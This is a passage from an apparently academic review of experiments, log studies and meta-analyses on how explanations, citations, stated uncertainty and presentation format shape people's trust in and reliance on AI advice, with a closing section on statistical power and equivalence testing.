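Of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues showed with wrong answers, three happened to contain contradictory statements. People relied less on these answers than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or with none. The researchers did not assign the contradictions to questions at random, so the three questions may also have differed in other ways. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, but a false statement does not always contradict the rest of the text. For example, the false claim that Tokyo hosted the Olympics in 1940 is consistent with the rest of its explanation.

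Explanations can also express uncertainty. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in answers worded as certain. The researchers chose these wordings without regard to the model's confidence, which they measured as the probability it assigned to its answer. This probability separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations separated them less well, with an AUC of only about 0.6.

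Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. With four options, a person who doubts the model's answer still has to know which of the other three is correct.

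### Citations and evidence

Sources had a different effect from explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Links made people rely more on correct answers, though less so than explanations did, and less on incorrect ones. The lower reliance on incorrect answers would fit Fok and Weld's argument about verification if people had opened the links and found that they contradicted the answer. But Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) note in *Show me the evidence* that people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and suggest that the benefit may have come partly from the credibility of the sources.

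Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations need to be relevant to increase trust. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people saw valid citations, which a Google search for the answer had found, while others saw random links taken from earlier participants' questions. Because the search took place after the chatbot had answered, even the valid citations were not the sources of its answers.

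Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one citation and five could easily be chance. Ding and colleagues estimate that valid citations raised trust by 0.394 points and that random ones received 0.268 points less than valid ones. Random citations would then have raised trust by

0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126 points.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the remaining 0.126 could well be chance, because each of the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.09. The analysis also treats a person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The evidence that relevance affects trust is somewhat better than the evidence that random citations increase it.

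Most people never looked at where a citation led. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and people had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 did this at least once, and they did it for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (about 10%). Those who never looked could respond only to the presence of a citation, so any effect of relevance must have come from the 83 who did. People who checked tended to trust the answer less, but they may have checked because they already distrusted it.

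Warren and colleagues made the evidence much easier to reach by putting it on the same screen as the answer. Their 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model labeled each claim true or false and gave a level of certainty. It was right on four of the eight. Participants could open the two documents the model had used, and they decided whether to use its answer or do more research.

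One group saw an explanation of the verdict. Another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted with each other or with the claim. The third saw only a sentence that restated the verdict and the model's certainty.

| | Restatement only | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
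| Decisions in which people said they used the evidence | 68% | 71% | 65% |
| Decisions in which people said they used the explanation | 34% | 61% | 59% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |

People who read an explanation opened less of the evidence but made similar decisions. The three groups did not differ detectably in how often they used the verdict (*p* = 0.16) or in how much they trusted the system. Warren and colleagues had expected the uncertainty explanations to reduce over-reliance, but some participants found them contradictory and confusing.

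People with more trust in the system tended to use its explanations more often (*r* = 0.26) and the evidence less often (*r* = −0.29). Both correlations are weak, and neither shows whether trust or use came first. One participant gave distrust as the reason for checking ("I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed"), while others wrote that they lost trust when the verdict contradicted the evidence. People with more trust also followed the verdict more often overall (*r* = 0.43), although the paper reports negative correlations within each of the three groups. The groups were similar in both trust and use of the verdict, so these results are hard to reconcile, and at least one is probably an error.

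Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence let people judge the system successfully whichever explanation they saw. This is plausible, since people used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. But every participant had access to the evidence, so the study can't compare them with people who lacked it. The stated certainty also helped people decide, as they used 63% of the more certain verdicts and 47% of the less certain ones. Declining a right verdict was not always under-reliance, because the model reported a certainty below 50% for half of the claims, which gave people a good reason to do more research.

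The instructions may also have affected how much people checked. In early trials, people spent so long reading the evidence that they ignored the system, so the researchers asked them whether to use the verdict instead of whether the claim was true, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. People with many claims to review might check far less.

Surface features can influence people even when they read the evidence. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to judge a document's reliability from its language or its use of statistics. One participant agreed with the system when the documents had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing identified the sources as respectable.

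### What predicts a right answer and what persuades

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, compared the features of explanations associated with correct answers and those associated with human acceptance. They organised quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, a team gave its own answer, then saw the answers of two AI systems, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, before giving a final answer.

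The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation, including its length, readability, use of quotations and quality of reasoning. They then tested how well each feature, on its own, predicted whether the AI's answer was right and whether the players selected it.

| Outcome | Feature | Accuracy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer was right | Understanding of the question | 76% |
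| | Coherence of the reasoning | 72% |
| Players selected the answer | Quotations | 70% |
| | Similarity of meaning | 66% |
| | Word overlap | 63% |

Evidence grounding was the only feature among the six best predictors of both outcomes. An explanation had this feature if it tied its answer to specific clues in the question. In one match, an AI system agreed with the team's first answer and reported 95% confidence. A second system gave a different answer with 80% confidence, but its explanation cited the text of the question. The players trusted that explanation more and switched to the second system's answer, which was right.

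Gor and colleagues conclude that players relied on surface signals and overlooked better signs of a right answer. About 59% of the AI answers were right, so a rule that called every answer right would be about 59% accurate. A language model rated the explanations for understanding and coherence, and it may have given some lower ratings because it detected that the answer was wrong. Players who didn't know the answer could not have done this.

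It is also unclear how much the features of an explanation influenced the players. When teams revised their guesses, they mostly relied on agreement between AI answers (55% of decisions) or their own knowledge (35%), and relied on an explanation in only 4%. Players may therefore have had other reasons for selecting answers whose explanations contained quotations. To find out whether quotations persuade people, researchers would have to add them to some explanations at random.

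A quotation from the question can be more than a superficial cue because players can use it to check whether the answer fits the clue. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues.

### Fit to the reader and manner of delivery

Language models can also adapt an explanation to its reader. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested this with an invented city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. The 407 participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. After talking to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, they answered both questions again.

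The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but varied their presentation in two ways. For contextualisation, it said it would explain the matter in terms of the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and used analogies from that field. For warmth, it added greetings, praise and emojis. The experiment crossed the two factors, and about 100 people saw each combination.

The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts most. Contextualisation and warmth each made the assistant about seven points less persuasive on the 100-point scale when used alone. If the two effects added up, an assistant with both would have been about 14 points less persuasive. It was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.285).

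This interaction may not replicate. Yazan and colleagues calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.20 for either factor and 0.24 for the interaction, but the effects they found were smaller, at 0.15 for each factor and 0.20 for the interaction. When the analysis accounted for the length and readability of the replies, the interaction remained statistically significant, but the separate effects of contextualisation and warmth did not.

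Neither contextualisation nor warmth detectably changed trust or people's decisions. With every version of the assistant, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it, while 9.5% of those who had first rejected it changed their minds. The arguments seem to have mattered more than their presentation, though the study had no group that reconsidered without talking to the assistant. The scenario had no correct answer, so the switches cannot count as over-reliance.

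A contextualised explanation is relevant to the reader because it draws on something the reader knows or cares about, but it is not necessarily relevant to the task, which is the kind of relevance that matters for classifiers. A nurse who reads an analogy between flood sensors and a patient's monitor learns nothing about whether the city's budget is too large. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that the added references contained no information about the budget, and suggest that they may have weakened the arguments by diluting them. In this experiment, contextualisation was closer to a change of format, with some irrelevant content added.

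Relevance to the reader and relevance to the task would coincide if the user's circumstances were part of the problem. For example, an assistant that advises a nurse on her pension has to consider her salary and age, so an explanation that mentions them is relevant to both. A fair test would compare that explanation with one that merely uses a hospital analogy. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment that comes closer to this test, in which researchers matched explanations to the criteria people used to make their own decisions. This changed the content of the explanations and made people agree with the AI's advice more often in two of three tasks.

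## Evidence from professionals and from real use

Professionals should be better than students or online volunteers at judging whether an explanation is relevant, because they know the task. A doctor knows that pneumonia affects the lungs, so a heat map that highlights the collarbones should make her suspicious. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible, partly so that clinicians can review it. A 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA, tested whether such review protects clinicians from a bad model.

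### Clinicians and a biased X-ray model

The researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

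The clinicians judged two patients without help and six with a model that scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. Half of them, chosen at random, also saw a heat map whenever a score was above 50. The heat map marked the regions of the X-ray that had most affected the score.

The model was reasonably accurate for three of the six patients and biased about one diagnosis for the other three. The trial's registration, in Trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three versions of the bias. One always gave pneumonia a high score if the patient was 80 or older. Another gave heart failure a high score if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, and the third gave COPD a high score if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

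The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the pneumonia version, in which the researchers trained a model to predict age but presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The model's heat map highlighted bones outside the lungs, because bone density is a sign of age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

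| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no model (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The difference was similar with the standard model, about 1.5 points, although its heat maps rarely had misplaced highlights. If clinicians had used the misplaced highlights to catch the biased model's errors, heat maps should have improved accuracy much more with that model.

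The confidence interval includes a gain of seven points, which would have recovered nearly two-thirds of the accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased model. The experiment therefore shows that heat maps are an unreliable safeguard, but it does not rule out that they help. The model was biased about only one of the three diagnoses, so if the accuracy figures average over all three, as the registration describes, accuracy on that diagnosis fell by more than 11 points.

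### Why the clinicians may have reacted less than the students

Students who saw red boxes over irrelevant parts of cat and dog photographs had a lower opinion of the classifier. Trained clinicians are probably no worse than students at noticing irrelevance, and differences between the two experiments could explain the results.

The students estimated how often the classifier was right, while the clinicians had to make a diagnosis. Clinicians who distrusted the model would still have had to diagnose the patient themselves, and clinicians working alone got more than a quarter of these judgements wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, describes two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust. Jabbour and colleagues may have missed a similar drop in trust because their main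 outcome was accuracy.

The students also had more chances to notice a problem. They saw 40 photographs, rated the explanation for each one, and either always or never saw irrelevant boxes. The clinicians saw only three cases from the biased model, and nobody told them which ones they were. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the clinicians did not know that models could be systematically biased.

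A red box on a sofa is also easier to interpret than a heat map on a spine, because a clinician has to guess that a bright patch over the bones means "this patient is old". Jabbour similarly said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. The image filter would be even harder to spot, since it can change the whole X-ray without leaving a mark in any particular place. The researchers suggested that a written description might work better, according to Healthcare Dive. A sentence such as "high risk because the patient is over 80" would at least state the reason.

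Even that sentence might not have alarmed every clinician, because pneumonia is more common in old people and obesity raises the risk of heart failure. The biased model was flawed because it based the diagnosis on one risk factor alone. The highlighted bones did not show whether the patient had pneumonia, but they revealed the patient's age, which is somewhat relevant, so they had an indirect connection to the diagnosis that a sofa lacks.

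Finally, Jabbour and colleagues varied relevance and the quality of the advice together, since the biased model both gave worse advice and showed stranger heat maps. The experiment can therefore show whether those heat maps helped compared with none. It cannot show how clinicians would have responded to the same wrong advice with a neat highlight over the lungs, which they might have followed even more often.

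Heat maps may add little for specialists even when nobody has tampered with the model. In an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone and 87.7% with a model's predictions. Adding a heat map to the predictions raised this to 88.5%, an increase that could be due to chance.

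### Boxes or reference images

Changing the type of explanation had a clearer effect on physicians in another experiment. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and other institutions ran it between April and September 2022 and published it in 2024. The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. Each examined eight chest X-rays and then saw advice from a simulated system, which was right about six. They could accept the advice, edit it or reject it.

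One group saw local explanations, which were boxes around the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other group saw what the researchers called global explanations, which placed the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the system had found the two similar. Three radiologists prepared both kinds by hand.

| | Boxes | Typical example |
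|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |
| Correct diagnosis overall | 75.7% | 70.7% |

When the advice was correct, physicians shown boxes did better than those shown typical examples. The study found no difference between the groups when the advice was wrong, but there were fewer of these cases, which made a difference harder to detect. Neither group's reliance on the advice was well calibrated. The advice was correct in 75% of cases, so physicians who accepted all of it would have been as accurate as the group shown boxes and more accurate than the group shown typical examples.

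The researchers also calculated "simple trust", a measure that is high when a physician agrees with the advice quickly. Boxes raised it whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers describe this as "reliance without verification" and warn that it could lead to over-reliance. But physicians who agreed quickly may still have checked the advice, since a box shows where to look and could make checking faster than comparing two whole X-rays. Speed alone doesn't show whether they checked, and the accuracy figures give no clear sign that boxes led to more mistakes when the advice was wrong.

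Physicians did not seem to notice the effect. The type of explanation made no detectable difference to how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. With only a questionnaire, the researchers would probably have concluded that the type of explanation didn't matter.

When the advice was right, boxes helped the non-radiologists only if the system reported high confidence, and helped the radiologists only if it reported low confidence. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence swayed non-experts, while experts were sceptical of typical examples that came with low confidence. However, at high confidence the boxes were also more precise and the examples more typical, so either the confidence figure or the explanations could have caused the pattern.

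The comparison also doesn't isolate format, because a box marks a location in the patient's X-ray, while a typical example shows what the disease usually looks like. Because every physician saw some explanation, the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than the advice alone.

### Familiar formats

Professionals might trust a system too easily if it presents information in a form they are used to. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment in which Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists support from a language model. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and to better calibrated reliance on the model. A differential diagnosis, the list of possible conditions that doctors routinely draw up, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This may be because the format is familiar, or because a list leaves out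 the steps in which a reader could have found a mistake.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with specialist users about three kinds of explanation for a system that judges from scans how far a cancer has spread. They expressed most trust in the explanation that followed clinical reasoning, although it also took the most mental effort. An abstract visualisation often undermined their trust. The third kind let them check individual lesions, and their confidence rose when it matched what they had seen and fell when it exposed an error.

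These comments fit the idea that professionals treat features as evidence about the system. They also suggest that a poor format can prevent people from judging relevance, since they cannot compare an unreadable picture with their own reasoning. Interviews help find such reasons, which accuracy scores don't measure. But people may not know what influenced them, as the physicians who saw boxes apparently did not. An explanation that sounds like a colleague's may also be just as convincing when it is wrong.

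### Insect experts and first impressions

Expertise can also protect people by letting them see that the answer itself is wrong. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) compared people with at least a year of university coursework in entomology with novices, most of whom studied computing. The 111 participants included in the analysis all saw the same 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, of which a simulated classifier labelled 19 correctly and 21 incorrectly. Half of each group saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw all the incorrect ones first.

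Every label came with a highlight over the parts of the animal that an entomologist on the team would have used to identify it, so the explanations were relevant even when the labels were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs and estimated the classifier's accuracy at the end.

Novices overestimated the system's accuracy whether they saw its mistakes or its correct labels first, and the order made no detectable difference to their trust. They apparently could not spot enough of the mistakes. Experts who saw the mistakes first had the lowest average trust of any group. Experts who saw the correct labels first began with more trust and lost it as the mistakes accumulated (interaction between expertise and order for average trust, *F*(1, 107) = 26.14, *p* < 0.001).

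The order affected experts' final judgements as well as their average ratings. Those who began with 21 mistakes then saw 19 correct labels in a row, but only eight of the 27 wrote that their trust had increased. Eleven expressed strong distrust, and five said their trust had fallen. One noticed the improvement but did not regain trust, because the earlier misidentifications "were too scandalous". Of the 28 experts who saw the correct labels first, 21 described the expected fall in trust.

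This conflicts with the Bayesian account, under which the same 40 answers should produce about the same estimate of average accuracy in any order. It is easier to defend as caution, since a user who has seen 21 consecutive mistakes may reasonably want more than 19 correct answers before relying on the system. The order was also deliberately extreme, and a real classifier would usually mix its right and wrong answers.

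Nourani and colleagues kept the explanations the same throughout and had no group without them, so the novices' trust may have come from the sensible highlights or from ignorance of insects. The experiment does show that relevant explanations were not enough to let novices detect a classifier that was wrong more than half the time. The radiologists in the box experiment had an advantage similar to that of the entomologists. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated correct advice 1.23 points more useful than incorrect advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.39 points more useful.

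An expert who can recognise a tarantula can reject the label "grasshopper" without seeing a strange explanation. Respiratory failure is harder to identify, even for the expert clinicians who used the biased X-ray model. For many of their patients, the misplaced heat map may have been the clearest sign of a problem, and the clinicians seldom seem to have acted on it.

### What users do in real conversations

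Participants in experiments know researchers are watching them, and many have no stake in the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) instead examines what people wrote to language models for their own purposes. It uses two collections of conversations, one that people had shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and one from ChatGPT users who had agreed to contribute theirs. The conversations date from October 2025 or earlier, so they predate the current models.

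The unit of analysis was an answer and the user's next message. Users were checking if they asked for evidence, grounds or confirmation, and challenging if they disputed the answer or offered a different one. A message that did both counted as a challenge. For example, suppose a model says that applications close on Friday, according to an official notice. A user who asks where the notice says so is checking, one who replies that it says Monday is challenging, and one who moves on to the next question is accepting.

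A language model assigned these labels to 489,283 pairs of messages. One person reviewed a sample of 200 messages labelled as checking and 200 labelled as challenging, and agreed with an estimated 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels. This suggests that most of the labelled cases are genuine, but the review did not measure how many cases the model missed or whether a second person would have agreed.

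In about a quarter of the pairs, the user was not responding to a claim that could be checked. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the remaining 368,644 pairs. The answers often appealed to research, experts or other authorities (31.9%) but rarely contained a web address (1.3%), and the two were barely associated. The software that detected these appeals wrongly flagged many answers, so the true share may be closer to 21%, or higher than that if it also missed some.

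The next table shows how some features of an answer were related to the user's response. A ratio of 1.10 means that, other things being equal, if users checked 10 times per 100 acceptances after answers without the feature, they checked 11 times per 100 after answers with it.

| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
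| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

The ratios for web addresses come from a coarser analysis that adjusted for the platform but not for the exact model version. Expressions of uncertainty were the only feature clearly associated overall with one response more than the other, and the difference was slight. In conversations about technical problems, users were somewhat more likely to check an answer that expressed uncertainty and less likely to challenge it.

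These findings do not show that links make people suspicious. A user who has already asked for a source will probably get an answer with a link, and may well keep asking questions. Contentious topics could also lead to both more links and more disputes. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the opening topic, the length of the answer and the stage of the conversation, but could not adjust for a user's doubts. An experiment deals with this problem through random assignment.

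The features of an answer also predicted the user's next action poorly. A model that used only those features had an AUC of 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. One that used only the opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation reached 0.59. Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer ones, users checked or challenged at least 70% of the answers they responded to. Who the users were and what they wanted may therefore have mattered more than how an answer was worded.

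None of these labels measures trust. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" may trust the model enough to expect its reply to settle the matter, while someone who moves on may have lost interest or looked up the answer elsewhere. The logs do not record clicks on links or searches in another window. They also do not capture the user's reaction to the last answer in each conversation, because there was no next message to label, so a user who left satisfied looks the same as one who left in disgust. Nor do they show whether users acted on the answers. Biswas and Lin did not determine whether the answers were right, so their results cannot show over-reliance or under-reliance.

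### Testing explanations in working systems

Neither the experiments with clinicians nor the log studies randomly varied the relevance or format of explanations in a system that people were already using for their work. The clinicians made decisions about written cases, so their decisions could not harm a patient. The logs recorded people using real systems, but nobody varied the explanations they saw.

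Format would be fairly easy to test this way. A hospital that already uses an X-ray model could randomly show each doctor either boxes or a written list of findings, record which recommendations the doctor overrides, and compare them with the diagnoses that later tests confirm. Relevance is harder to test, because no hospital should give its doctors a deliberately biased model. Researchers could look for cases where the model's ordinary heat maps fall outside the lungs, though those patients might differ in other ways. A safer experiment would add written warnings to a random half of those heat maps and test whether doctors catch more of the model's mistakes.

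## Reviews, meta-analyses and the strength of the evidence

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Because experiments use different scales, researchers usually divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation of individual scores. A standardised difference of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. Three meta-analyses cover how well people make decisions with a system's help, and a fourth covers trust.

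### The average effect on decisions

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) searched the literature up to February 2022 for *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* and found nine articles with the data they needed. Haag (2026) included three times as many in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. Both looked at people's accuracy on classification tasks. The table gives standardised differences with 95% confidence intervals.

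| | Articles | Explanation added to a recommendation | Recommendation with explanation, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 9 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| Haag | 27 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the recommendation. In the experiments used to calculate the 0.07, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was mostly between 5 and 12 percentage points, so a gain of 0.09 standard deviations is between half a percentage point and one percentage point.

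Even that may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which is higher if, for example, the researchers leave many participants out of the analysis or do not explain how they assigned people to groups. The average gain from explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain was 0.07, and its interval included zero (−0.01 to 0.15). The two meta-analyses also share some experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate ones.

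Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test whether people and systems together outperform the better of the two alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), although it did better than people alone by 0.64. When the people were better than the system, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, but when the system was better, the combination did worse than the system by 0.54.

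Vaccaro and colleagues detected no difference between systems that gave explanations and systems that did not, and they suggest that researchers may want to pay less attention to explanations. That advice seems premature, because experiments with explanations differ from those without them in their tasks, participants and systems, which can hide an effect. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check.

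### The average relationship with trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and users' trust. They call this correlation moderate, but it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

In an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation of 0.2 would correspond to a standardised difference of about 0.4, several times the gain in accuracy. This fits the idea that explanations change attitudes more than they improve decisions, as irrelevant neuroscience seems to do. But a correlation can arise even if explanations have no effect. If the same people rate how explainable and how trustworthy a system is, a good overall impression could raise both ratings.

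### Relevance and format within the averages

None of the four meta-analyses tests whether the effect of an explanation depends on the relevance of its features, and none isolates the effect of format. Schemmer and colleagues grouped the studies they reviewed by data type. People given recommendations and explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.72 on text and 0.01 on tables, but the recommendations, rather than the explanations, may have caused this difference. Atf and Lewis counted the formats used in the studies they reviewed but did not test whether trust varied between them.

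Haag comes closest to comparing presentation formats, as it compares three types of explanation. Compared with recommendations alone, feature attributions raised accuracy by 0.11 and examples raised it by 0.07, while counterfactuals lowered it by 0.02. These differences could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.49). Haag treats the types as alternative ways of presenting information, but they also differ in content. The validity of the explanations would have been closer to relevance or faithfulness, but Haag could not include it, or users' trust, because most studies did not report suitable measures or varied too little.

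The pooled results therefore describe whatever mixture of explanations researchers happened to test. Suppose three-quarters of the explanations had relevant features and raised accuracy by 0.2, while the rest had irrelevant features and lowered it by 0.24. The average would be

0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.09,

which is also the average if every explanation raised accuracy by 0.09.

In Haag's comparison with recommendations alone, chance could not account for about half of the variation between results. Removing five unusual results reduced this share to 15%. Most of the experiments are therefore compatible with roughly the same small effect, which makes large opposite effects among them less likely. However, if few of them used irrelevant features, their similarity is weak evidence of what such features do.

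Some of the most informative experiments on relevance and format would not qualify for this kind of meta-analysis. Haag excluded experiments in which people predicted a model's output, which would rule out the cat-and-dog experiment. Haag also excluded experiments in which the same people worked with several kinds of support, which would rule out the comparisons of leaf photographs with rose charts. Both rules are sensible for a study of decision accuracy, but a meta-analysis of relevance would need different ones. It could have a panel rate the features in each experiment's materials.

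### What each sample size can detect

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will find a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a 5% significance threshold. To compare two groups whose true averages differ by *d* standard deviations, they then need about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

people per group. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the power. Because *d* is squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

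| People per group | Difference the experiment can detect with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 |
| 71 | 0.47 |
| 394 | 0.2 |

The first row applies to the cat-and-dog experiment, in which about 20 of the 60 students saw each type of explanation. If relevant boxes had raised perceived accuracy by half a standard deviation, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the increase.

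Statistically significant effects in small experiments also tend to be overestimates. With 20 people per group, the observed difference must be about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect were 0.3, every significant result in the right direction would be at least twice the true size.

The evidence that irrelevant boxes did harm is stronger. On the students' predictions, the difference between irrelevant boxes and no boxes had a *p*-value below 0.001, which implies an observed difference of more than about 1.1 standard deviations. Its 95% confidence interval would start at about half a standard deviation or higher, so the effect was very probably real, though its size is uncertain.

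In the egg experiment, which had 71 people per format, explanations raised trust by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The experiment had about a 30% chance of detecting a difference that large between two formats. An 80% chance would have required around 260 people per format.

### Why interactions need so many people

Experiments need even larger samples to show that the effect of format depends on relevance. Suppose a clearer format raises trust by 0.375 standard deviations when the features are relevant and by 0.225 when they are irrelevant. The average effect of format is 0.3, but the interaction is only half as large, at 0.375 − 0.225 = 0.15.

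In an experiment with four equal groups, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect, which quadruples the sample needed. The interaction is also half the size of the main effect, which quadruples the sample again. Detecting the average effect of format would take about 350 people, but detecting the interaction would take sixteen times as many, or about 5,600.

A reversal would be much easier to detect. If the clearer format raised trust by 0.3 with relevant features and lowered it by 0.3 with irrelevant ones, the interaction would be 0.6, and 350 participants would be enough to detect it. An experiment of ordinary size can therefore test whether displaying an irrelevant feature clearly lowers trust, but not whether it just raises trust slightly less than displaying a relevant one does. Raees and Papangelis report that the 22 reliance experiments they reviewed had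 an average of 309 participants. With that many people divided into four groups, an experiment could detect an interaction of about 0.64.

The cat-and-dog experiment had about ten students for each combination of explanation type and accuracy. It had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if the difference between two explanation types changed by about 1.8 standard deviations from one accuracy level to another. It found no sign that the effect of the boxes depended on the classifier's accuracy, but this is very weak evidence that the effect was independent of accuracy.

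Researchers sometimes test an effect separately in two situations and conclude that it differs between them because it is significant in only one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why this is a mistake. In this experiment, people received AI advice with or without an explanation in ordinary language. Explanations increased how often people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (*p* = 0.007). When the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.515).

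It would be tempting to conclude that explanations made people follow correct advice more often without affecting their response to wrong advice. But on the log-odds scale used in the analysis, explanations increased adherence by 0.233 for correct advice and by 0.092 for wrong advice, with standard errors of 0.087 and 0.141. The difference between the two effects is

0.233 − 0.092 = 0.141, with a standard error of √(0.087² + 0.141²) ≈ 0.166.

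The difference is smaller than its standard error, and the paper's test gives *p* = 0.387. The paper therefore cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

Similarly, the test comparing Haag's three explanation types gives no reason to prefer feature attributions, even though only they had a significant effect on accuracy.

### Showing that formats are equivalent

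Chakraborty and colleagues titled their egg paper *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*. A non-significant result cannot establish that format does not matter, because an experiment that is too small can miss a real difference.

Equivalence testing is designed to support the claim that two explanation formats have nearly the same effect on trust. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. They then test whether the true difference is above the lower limit and, separately, whether it is below the upper limit. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researchers can call the formats equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

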